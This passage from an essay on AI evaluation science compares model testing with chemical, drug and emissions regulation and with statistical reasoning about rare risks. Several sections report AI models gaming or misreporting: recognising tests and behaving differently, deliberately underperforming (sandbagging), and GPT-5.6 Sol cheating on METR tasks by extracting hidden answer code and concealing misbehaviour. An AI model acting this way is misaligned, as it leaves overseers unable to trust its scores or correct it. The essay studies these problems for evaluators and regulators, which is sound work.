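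In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, called for a "science of evals". It argued that tests of AI models were not yet reliable enough to support important decisions, and cited a 2023 study in which small changes to the format of a question altered some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to such changes. But because prompting methods kept improving, testers could never be sure that a model had failed because it lacked the ability. Apollo compared the field to aviation, where inventors first tried to get aeroplanes to fly, then agreed on informal practices, and only later wrote detailed standards based on statistics. It wanted researchers to do the equivalent work for AI so that evaluations could eventually be "ready for law".

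The best reply to the comparison with aviation is that it is misleading. Engineers find out what temperatures and loads a wing can stand and keep the aircraft within them, without proving that the wing can never break. A language model meets far more varied conditions than a wing does, and it may be impossible to prove that no prompt will ever bring out a dangerous ability. On this view, testers should concentrate on finding dangerous behaviour quickly, and researchers should learn to predict what models can do. Standards will follow from that knowledge, and people who start by copying the standards of older industries may end up with official-looking numbers that don't help anyone predict what a model will do.

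Apollo answered that it also wanted better predictions, and that evidence of safety matters as well as evidence of danger. When a company runs all its tests and finds nothing, people will take that as a sign of safety, however carefully the company words its report. This is a strong point, because release decisions cannot wait for a mature science. People will interpret clean results in the meantime, and it is better if they know how hard the testers tried.

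The two sides are partly talking about different standards. A rule that testers must keep their records, name the model version and set thresholds in advance would be useful whichever tests turn out to be good, and would be easy to revise. A rule that every developer must run a particular virology test, and may release any model that scores below 40%, would be much riskier. STREAM is one of the safer kind, and its authors expect to update it.

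A reporting standard can do harm if officials use it as a filter. GLP began as a remedy for fraud, and thirty years later agencies were using it to decide which studies of BPA to rely on. An Illinois auditor who has to judge whether a company's testing was "appropriate" might simply count STREAM points. A company's well-documented but insensitive test could then score higher than a study by a small university team that found a new danger but had no money for a human baseline. Auditors could avoid this by asking for missing items instead of deducting points for them, and by judging separately whether the test could have found the danger.

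## Test subjects that recognise the test

Testing to a protocol depends on a chemical having the same effect whether or not anybody is recording the result, as captan does in a rat. Good Laboratory Practice guards against careless or dishonest people, not against a chemical that acts differently during a study.

Products that contain software can break this assumption, as American regulators found out from Volkswagen's diesel cars.

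### Volkswagen's defeat devices

A car's official emissions test takes place indoors, on rollers, and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The controls were less effective in normal driving, and nearly half a million cars in the United States emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service. The Clean Air Act bans such software, known as a "defeat device".

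The first of these cars were 2009 models, and for years the official test showed nothing wrong. Repeating it in other laboratories would have given the same clean result. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, studied the cars' emissions in use. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their analysis raised the questions that led the EPA and California's regulator to the software. Emissions were too high in both older and newer models, which cleaned their exhaust in different ways, so a single faulty part was an unlikely explanation.

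On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices. A week later it told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported. This goes against the usual aim of a protocol, which is to have every laboratory do the same thing. A fixed sequence of speeds makes cars easy to compare, but it also makes the test easy for software to detect. Varying the test makes cheating harder but makes the results somewhat less comparable.

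### How often models recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose, but an AI model can come to distinguish tests from ordinary use without any such plan, because its training teaches it to pick up on small cues in whatever it reads. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They measure whether a model's answers, written reasoning or internal activity differ between tests and real use, not whether the model is conscious.

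One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones, then asked twelve models whether each record came from a test. They scored the answers using AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

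The scores depend on the questions researchers ask. A set of questions that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and using one fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The scores also depend on which model produced the real sessions, and every model that judged them rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but small differences between models in earlier studies may not mean much.

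A model that can identify a test when asked may never raise the question unprompted, so researchers read its written reasoning to find out how often it does. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave o3, an OpenAI model, alignment tests at several points during its training. These tests are invented situations in which a model could misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log. An automatic monitor looked for reasoning in which o3 described the situation as a test of alignment. The share of cases with such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. On tests of ability, it stayed at zero.

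A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), reports that o3 did not learn this reasoning by practising on alignment tests, because its training had not included any. The figure covers only what o3 wrote down. When the researchers showed o3 finished records and asked which were tests, it had not become significantly better at telling. The training had probably changed how often o3 brought up the subject rather than how well it could recognise a test. The researchers studied only this model in depth, although they saw similar increases in newer ones.

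In one scenario, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking its answers, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of the stage as at the beginning. The log-falsification test is harder to interpret. Between the end of that stage and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have worked as intended, or o3 may have learned to leave such reasoning out of what it writes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet distinguish these explanations.

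Researchers can sometimes find a distinction in a model's internals that never appears in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. This does not show that the models used the distinction.

### Whether recognition changes the results

OpenAI has found a case in which models behaved worse in a test than in real use, the reverse of the fear that they will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an AI agent respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged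 from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The models mentioned that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, depending on the model, but what they thought was being tested seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test concerned respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it concerned malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. This makes some sense, since a model that takes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

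Correct guesses might be more common on easy tasks, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the right or the wrong objective changed the success rate a good deal, in opposite directions. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, where cases were only approximately matched.

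A test that always scored models 20 points too low would still be usable, because officials could add the 20 points back. A gap that varies from 10 to 37 points is much harder to correct for, so a model that scores 20 points below a rival may do just as well in real use.

Tests can also err in the more worrying direction, by making a model look safer than it is. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's account of an outside assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. When Anthropic then suppressed one of the internal signals associated with tests, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. So at least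 some of its good behaviour in the original tests probably depended on that signal.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues reported in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's result fairly well. A model's mention of a test is little help in judging how far to trust its score, though its guess about the test's purpose may be more useful.

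These findings mostly concern tests of behaviour. Tests of dangerous ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers this possible. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly in the test, or it might underperform to get released or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic also thinks that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge would then be weak evidence of safety, even if the test's records were complete and accurate.

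More realistic tests help for a while. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI warned that evaluation awareness could lead it to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. According to Infobae, OpenAI also said that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if its simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

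Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the nearest thing AI has to measuring a car's emissions on the road. The West Virginia researchers needed only some cars and suitable equipment for their road tests, but researchers outside OpenAI cannot read Codex customers' sessions. So for now, only OpenAI can make this check on its own models.

### How METR scored a model that cheated

A model can also spoil a test by attacking the way testers grade it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, encountered this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra (METR, 2026).

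METR's main measurement is the 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

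GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and published the results for each option.

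| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None; METR considers the figure beyond the reliable range |

Under the standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. The interval describes only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks and runs, and its top is eight times its bottom. Counting the same runs as successes multiplies the estimate by about 24, to nearly seven times the top of that interval. So the choice of scoring rule mattered more than sampling error, and a reader who saw only the estimate and its interval would not have known how uncertain the result was.

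The interval for the middle estimate is far wider, and its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. This is also sampling error, but METR caused most of it by leaving out the runs with cheating, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three rules is fully correct. The standard rule counts a run with cheating as though Sol could not have done the task honestly, but Sol might have been able to. Counting the run as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the run out distorts the result if models cheat mostly on the hardest tasks. All three rules also depend on METR noticing the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

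METR reported all three figures and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. This was more useful than fixing the rule in advance. A good reporting standard would require a fixed rule, but having one would not have made 11.3 hours a good estimate.

METR still had to reach a conclusion. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it.

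Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but openly enough that OpenAI and METR noticed. This reassured METR, because it suggested that they would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. This is unusual, because a clean test result normally counts in a product's favour. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle the matter with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

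### Changes after the test

After the tests, developers go on changing their models, the tools connected to them and the amount of work they let them do.

Under American drug law, the FDA sorts changes to approved drugs by how much they could affect the product. A manufacturer normally needs approval in advance to change the formula in any important way, must notify the agency of moderate changes, and can list minor ones in an annual report. The manufacturer first judges which category applies, but the FDA writes the categories and can reject that judgement.

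In AI, the developer also writes the categories, even under the Illinois Act. Developers and testers often assess a new model by comparing it with an older one. METR had earlier examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an updated OpenAI programming model, and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement", finding no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or affordances (the tools and access it had). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May about the chemical, biological and other risks of Claude Opus 4.8.

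Comparing a new model with an older one saves time and is often sensible. Most new medical devices that need FDA clearance get it through a similar argument, that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. But the argument depends on the assessment of the older model, and if that model recognised its tests, the error carries over to the new model's assessment. A new model that is weaker overall may also be better at one dangerous task. Small changes can also add up unnoticed unless the developer compares every version with the same well-tested model.

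New uses are harder to deal with. A doctor may prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer cannot promote it for that purpose without new evidence, which gives it a reason to run another trial. A general-purpose AI model has no list of approved uses, so a new use does not trigger a test. If a company connects a tested model to a laboratory's ordering system, the model can do more than it could before, although nobody has altered it.

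Medical devices offer a better precedent than drugs. A manufacturer that expects to update its software can submit a plan to the FDA describing the changes and how it will test each one, and then make them without a new application. AI developers could write such plans into their safety frameworks. A plan might state which tests the developer must rerun if a model gets internet access, a longer time limit or further training, and which results would stop the change.

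In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a broader rule, under which regulators would make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. One assumption is that testers brought out the model's full ability. This may be defensible for misuse by people, since testers can have versions without safety training and more access than any customer gets. But Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

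They would halt development of high-risk systems when the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, that would stop much of frontier development now, and few governments would agree to it. But regulators could require the list of assumptions without the halt, and it would take developers little work. A developer would have to write down that a conclusion holds only if the model did not recognise the test, or only while it lacks certain tools. A company that later added those tools could not easily claim that the old result still applied.

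## From a test result to a finding about safety

Suppose a developer has avoided all these problems. The model did not recognise the test, had every tool the testers could think of, and failed all ten attempts to break into the target. The developer still has to decide what this result means for safety, and ten failures are weaker evidence of safety than most people would guess.

A model that succeeds in 26% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% convention, testers who see ten straight failures can rule out only success rates above 26%. (A two-sided interval puts the limit at 31%.) To bring the limit down to 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours, so 299 attempts of that length would take more than 12,000 hours, and somebody would have to supervise them.

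Attackers can also make more attempts than testers. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 90% chance of failing all ten test runs, but a criminal who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Eight billion mice

Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) described the same problem with radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had accepted, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Confirming that increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

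The experiment needs so many mice because mutations also happen without radiation. In a group of mice that would have had 1,000 mutations anyway, the dose adds five, while chance alone often moves the total by about 30. The extra mutations would stand out only in a group with roughly 160,000 mutations, which would take a huge number of mice because mutations are rare. Raising the dose 30-fold makes the effect easier to see, but the experiment would still need about 10 million mice, and researchers would then have to work out how the results apply to people.

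Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific because they can be put in scientific terms, but scientists cannot answer them. Another of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculated it from the failure rates of individual parts, at about one in 10 million per reactor per year, but nobody could prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To check the figure directly, they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

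Weinberg used the word loosely. He applied it to the mouse experiment, which is merely too expensive, to predictions of what one person will do, such as President Kennedy's guesses about Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and to judgements about which research is most worth doing. A correspondent objected in a letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet.

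Nobody can yet say how much a given AI model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, but larger and better experiments would improve the estimate. Whether somebody will use the model to kill people is a different sort of question, because it depends on the decisions of a few very unusual people, which more testing of the model won't reveal.

Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever they could before anyone argued about the rest. His example was the supersonic airliner. He thought scientists should assess the link between extra sunlight and skin cancer, and politicians should decide whether to build the aircraft. The effect of its exhaust on the ozone layer lay somewhere in between.

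### Dividing by 100

Officials cannot test 8 billion mice, so for most harms other than cancer they use a safety factor of 100. They assume that the body can cope with a small enough dose, and that a hundredth of the highest dose found harmless in animals is small enough for people.

Suppose a laboratory feeds groups of rats 1, 5 or 25 milligrams of a weedkiller per kilogram of body weight every day, and finds liver damage only at 25. The highest dose without observed harm is 5, so the limit for people is a hundredth of that, 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 3 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

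| Step | Result (mg/kg a day) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose without observed harm | 5 | The experiment, including the laboratory's choice of doses |
| Divide by 10 for differences between animals and people | 0.5 | Convention, with some later support from data |
| Divide by 10 for differences among people | 0.05 | Convention, with some later support from data |
| Divide by 10 again if the study was too short | 0.005 | Convention, when the data are incomplete |

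The table follows the EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper on the agency's method. The EPA also divides by 10 if even the lowest dose tested did harm, and its scientists can add a factor of up to 10 if they think the evidence is poor. The extra factors protect the public and give the manufacturer a reason to do the missing study. Occasionally officials use no margin. A factor of 1 may be enough for fluoride's effect on teeth, because they already know how sensitive people respond.

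The EPA describes the original choice of safety factors as "rather arbitrary". It renamed them uncertainty factors because the old name suggested that a dose below the limit was perfectly safe. It says most toxicologists regard the limit as a crude estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten. But many people, including officials, treat it as a line between safe and unsafe doses. Different EPA offices sometimes chose different factors for the same chemical, and critics accused them of "tampering with the science", although the offices had used the same data and differed only in judgement.

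*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the factor of 100 to two FDA scientists, Lehman and Fitzhugh. An international committee adopted it for food additives in 1957. It was then also meant to cover the possibility of chemicals in food making each other more harmful. By the early 1980s experts had dropped that purpose and explained the factor as ten times ten, but they kept it at 100.

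In the 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick tried to divide each factor of 10 into smaller parts that scientists could replace with real measurements. His limited data would have justified a factor of 10 just for differences in how animals and people absorb and break down a chemical, leaving nothing for other differences between them. He chose parts that multiplied to 100 anyway, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" Keeping the total at 100 was sensible administration, but it does not show that 100 is the right number.

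The 5 milligrams in the example also depends on how the study was designed. If the laboratory had tested 10 milligrams instead and seen no harm, the limit would have doubled. Martin and colleagues point out that studies with fewer animals tend to produce higher no-effect doses because they miss more effects. Some doses on record as having no effect were associated with effects as large as 25%. A company may therefore get a higher limit by running a smaller, less sensitive study.

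A fixed factor may therefore protect people less than it appears to. Laboratories commonly test about 50 animals at each dose. Even if none falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could be as high as about 6%. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, dividing the dose by 100 leaves a risk of up to 58 in 100,000, even if people are no more sensitive than rats. Martin and colleagues say that experts generally want the risk to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But if the body can cope with doses up to some level, and the limit is below that level, the risk is zero. The experiment cannot show which of these is true.

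Toxicologists have a partial remedy, called the benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results, choose a small response such as 5% more sick animals, and estimate the dose that would cause it. They then base the limit on the low end of the estimate's margin of error. A small study has a wide margin, which lowers the limit, so the company has a reason to run a larger one.

AI developers could easily copy this. A developer that reported the highest success rate consistent with its tests, instead of the rate it observed, would have to write "up to 26%" after ten runs with no successes and "up to 1%" after 299. This would give it a reason to run more tests.

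### When the choice of curve decides the answer

Regulators often assume that no dose of a carcinogen is completely safe. They choose a risk small enough to ignore and work out which dose would cause it. The FDA has used a risk of one in a million. This is too small to measure directly, so they draw a curve through the results at high doses and extend it to lower ones.

Majone (1983), in *The Logic of Standard-Setting*, cites an FDA advisory committee's finding that the choice of dose-response curve can change the "safe" dose more than 100,000-fold. The curves often fit the measurements equally well, so the data cannot show which one to use. Bigger experiments do little to help. If none of 1,000 animals develops cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 in 1,000, at 90% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2 in a million at 99.9% confidence would take more than 3 million animals,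 with no cancers among them.

METR had a smaller version of this problem when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate went from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Majone argues that officials cannot simply pick the most cautious method, because there is always a more cautious one, and anyone who applies the principle consistently will end up allowing no exposure. Soviet toxicologists came close to this position. They treated any detectable change in an animal's normal responses, including its conditioned reflexes, as unacceptable, while Western toxicologists thought the body could safely absorb some stress. Majone thinks neither view contradicts known biology, but the difference between them partly explains why Soviet limits were often so much lower.

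### Ten attempts on a network

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated computer network from start to finish. In one set of ten attempts, a model completed the attack three times. Another set of ten had six completions.

The success rate may have doubled, but 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with one from about 26% to 88% (exact 95% intervals). Even if the true rate had not changed, chance could produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in up to about a quarter of such comparisons.

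Whether three completions are enough depends on the question. They are plenty for testing whether a model can do a task at all, since even one success would show that it can. They are poor evidence that one model is better than another, or that a model succeeds reliably. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than three successes are that it has one.

Even a precise success rate describes only how the model performed on the test. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety only if the testers have thought of every important way the model could do harm, and if success at the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model can't take over the simulated network but could persuade an employee to hand over a password, its failure is weak evidence of safety. Here too they find the assumptions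 easier to defend for misuse by people than for AI systems that act on their own, which may find methods that no person would think of.

A model's success on a test can be weak evidence of danger for a different reason. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where security staff are watching and can respond. So a test can be good evidence of safety and poor evidence of danger, or the reverse, and a single score is not enough to tell which.

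### A laboratory trial with beginners

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is to compare novices who have it with novices who don't. Hong and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025, in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material.

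Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The lower rate with AI is reassuring, but the difference was not statistically significant. A journalist could fairly report that AI did not help.

But the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the results are consistent, by a rough calculation, with AI making completion anywhere from about a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times its actual size.

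Hong and colleagues then estimated the effect on a typical task using data from all the tasks, which included many more successes. They estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people a quarter less successful or more than two and a half times as successful. They made this estimate after the main analysis, and it depends on their statistical assumptions, but it uses more of the evidence than a comparison of four people with five.

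A report on the trial could thus accurately state either that it found no significant effect or that it could not exclude a large one. An official who reads only the first statement could easily conclude that the models are safe, which the trial does not show. Developers have also replaced the models of mid-2025 with much stronger ones, so even a clear result would already be going out of date.

### How much evidence is enough

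Suppose an official has read the trial and must decide whether to restrict a model. There are two ways to be wrong. Restricting a safe model costs something, which we can call C1, and releasing a dangerous one costs C2. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then releasing it has an expected cost of p × C2, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Restriction is the better choice when

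p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The cut-off depends only on how the two costs compare.

| C2 divided by C1 | Restrict if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times worse than restricting a safe one, the official should restrict a model that has even a 2% chance of being dangerous. Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk. Anyone who accepts or rejects a claim might be wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad the mistake would be.

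In the 2025 trial, for example, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical task, if the uncertainty in the later estimate has the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks that doubling would be dangerous, and who accepts the factor of 50, should have restricted those models, but someone who thinks only a tenfold increase would be dangerous has almost no reason to worry. The trial can't settle which increase counts as dangerous.

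C1 can be substantial even when C2 is large. By default, Astra refuses nearly all requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, so honest programmers can't use it to check whether a flaw in their own software is real. With medicines, patients may die while an agency waits for better evidence. Exempting the people who most need access, as OpenAI does with its tier for verified security professionals, lowers C1 and therefore the amount of evidence officials need before they act.

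The company choosing the cut-off may also bear most of the loss from delaying its own model, in lost sales, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous one. If that harm is 50 times worse than the delay, but the company gives it only a tenth of the weight it should, its cut-off will be 17% instead of 2%. It could follow the formula and still release models that it ought to hold back. Competition adds another problem, because C2 should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. A company that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month will think its own restraint prevents very little.

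Majone doubts that regulators can use this kind of reasoning. To do it properly, they would need a probability for every scientific hypothesis and a value for every consequence, and he thinks no regulator is likely to supply them. He is right about exact numbers, but rough ones can still show which disagreements matter. Changing the estimate of harm from 50 to 100 times worse only moves the cut-off from about 2% to about 1%. A disagreement between experts over whether the probability of danger is 0.1% or 10% matters far more, and better tests might reduce it.

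### Whether scientists should leave values out

Many scientists would object that they should only report what the evidence shows and let officials worry about the consequences. The philosopher Heather Douglas calls this view the value-free ideal, which holds that social, ethical and political values should not influence scientists' reasoning. She rejects it in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (Douglas, 2009), the opening chapter of her book on science in policymaking.

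Douglas starts from the fact that evidence never proves a general claim. Astronomers had watched the sun rise for thousands of years and were wrong about what was moving. Scientists who declare a chemical safe are therefore accepting some chance of error, and if officials will rely on them, they can foresee who will suffer if they are mistaken. Douglas thinks scientists have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes, so they must ask how bad an error would be before deciding the evidence is sufficient. She adds that it would be intolerable for society to have to accept the conclusions of scientists who answered to nobody, because their choices about the burden of proof would affect everyone.

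Douglas also wants to protect the integrity of science, so in her account values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't take the place of evidence. A toxicologist may ask for stronger proof before calling a baby food additive safe, but she may not ignore a clean result because she dislikes the manufacturer.

Defenders of the ideal can reasonably reply that scientists could report the probability of danger and leave officials to weigh the consequences, which is how the formula divides the work. For example, a tester would report a 13% chance that a model doubles a beginner's success, and an official would decide whether that chance was too high.

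That goal is sensible but only partly achievable, because testers make judgements before they have any probability to report. They decide whether to count a cheating run as a failure, when to stop looking for better prompts, and which statistical model to use. Each decision makes one kind of mistake more likely than the other. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing results under several reasonable choices, but they can't cover every combination, so some of their judgements will still affect the reported probability.

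Todt, Rodríguez Alcázar and Luján (2010), in *Practical Values and Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision-making*, argue that the ideal is especially hard to defend in regulatory science. They use a case from the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette. Only ten years after a waste dump opened at Maxey Flats in Kentucky, radioactive material turned up two miles away. One group of scientists blamed careless management and thought the material had moved along the surface. Another thought the site itself was unsuitable. The evidence fitted both explanations, and the authorities accepted the first and kept the dump open. Later measurements ruled it out by detecting plutonium still further away, with higher concentrations deeper underground. By the time the authorities closed the dump, it had seriously harmed people and the environment.

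Todt and colleagues, like Shrader-Frechette, conclude that the authorities should have chosen between the explanations on the basis of protecting the public. The case supports a slightly different conclusion, that the authorities could have closed the dump without deciding which scientists were right. The possibility that the site was leaking underground was reason enough. Separating what to believe from what to do makes it easier to act early and to admit a mistake later.

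Values also affect the choice of test. Animal studies and studies of human populations usually take five to seven years, and Todt and colleagues put the cost at about $2 million per chemical. California's environmental agency therefore accepted faster, cheaper tests that are slightly less reliable, though a university toxicologist might regard them as second best. People go on using a chemical while officials wait for the better study, so waiting means treating the chemical as "innocent until proven guilty". Quick question-and-answer tests of AI models can be justified in a similar way if testers choose them because a rough answer now is more useful than a good one next year, and not because the tests are less likely to find problems.

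If a finding about safety has to depend partly on values, it matters whose values they are. In *FDA Evidentiary Standards and the need to Attend to Stakeholders’ Values*, de Melo-Martín considers aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain. Nobody had shown that reducing plaques helped patients, and more than a third of those who took the approved dose had brain swelling or bleeding. The agency emphasised that patients and their families were willing to accept the uncertainty. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

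De Melo-Martín points out that patients who want quick approval also want drugs that work, and that people who will develop the disease later need good evidence more than they need speed. Still, it is hard to tell desperate families that they have misjudged their own interests. Drug companies also gain from quick approval, so they have reason to work with the patient groups that ask for it. In AI, the interests are represented even less evenly. Customers who want a new model can say so, and the developer wants to sell it to them, but the possible victims of a future attack do not know who they are, so they cannot speak up.

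### "Reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

Developers mostly report their conclusions about dangerous abilities in a few standard phrases, which differ in how much the evidence has to show and in what the developer assumes when the evidence is unclear.

| Wording | What the evidence must show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the threshold | The model has the ability | The developer waits too long for proof |
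| The model has not reached the threshold | The model lacks the ability | The tests missed it |
| We cannot rule out that it has | Neither of these | The phrase applies to everything |
| We are treating it as if it had, as a precaution | Neither, but enough for concern | Unnecessary restrictions, or a vague label that nobody revisits |

Under the older approach, a developer adds safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas under a "cannot rule out" standard the model needs safeguards unless tests show that it is safe. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar position on Astra's cybersecurity abilities in August 2026, a few weeks before it decided that the model had reached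 Critical.

Where a mistake would do great harm, a phrase that triggers safeguards while the evidence is mixed is a better default. With a cut-off of 2%, a developer should act long before it is convinced that a model is dangerous, and such a phrase has roughly that effect. It also lets the developer act quickly without claiming to know more than it does.

Taken literally, though, "we cannot rule it out" is true of every model. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove a chemical completely harmless, and the same applies to models. So a developer that says "we cannot rule it out" about one model and "it has not reached the threshold" about another must have some probability in mind, even if it has never written it down. Unless the developer states that probability, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both. A rough statement would help, such as "we use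 this label when our experts think there is at least a 5% chance that the model has reached the threshold".

OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows how much the unstated standard matters. In cybersecurity, uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to add controls in August. In biology, scores below the warning levels were enough for it to keep the High safeguards, although it had called its warning level for the SHP2 protein test preliminary. The difference may be justified, since Astra had come close to the Critical description in cybersecurity, while its SHP2 score of 0.40 was well short of the warning level of 0.60. But a reader can't tell how much uncertainty OpenAI would have accepted in biology if the score had been 0.55.

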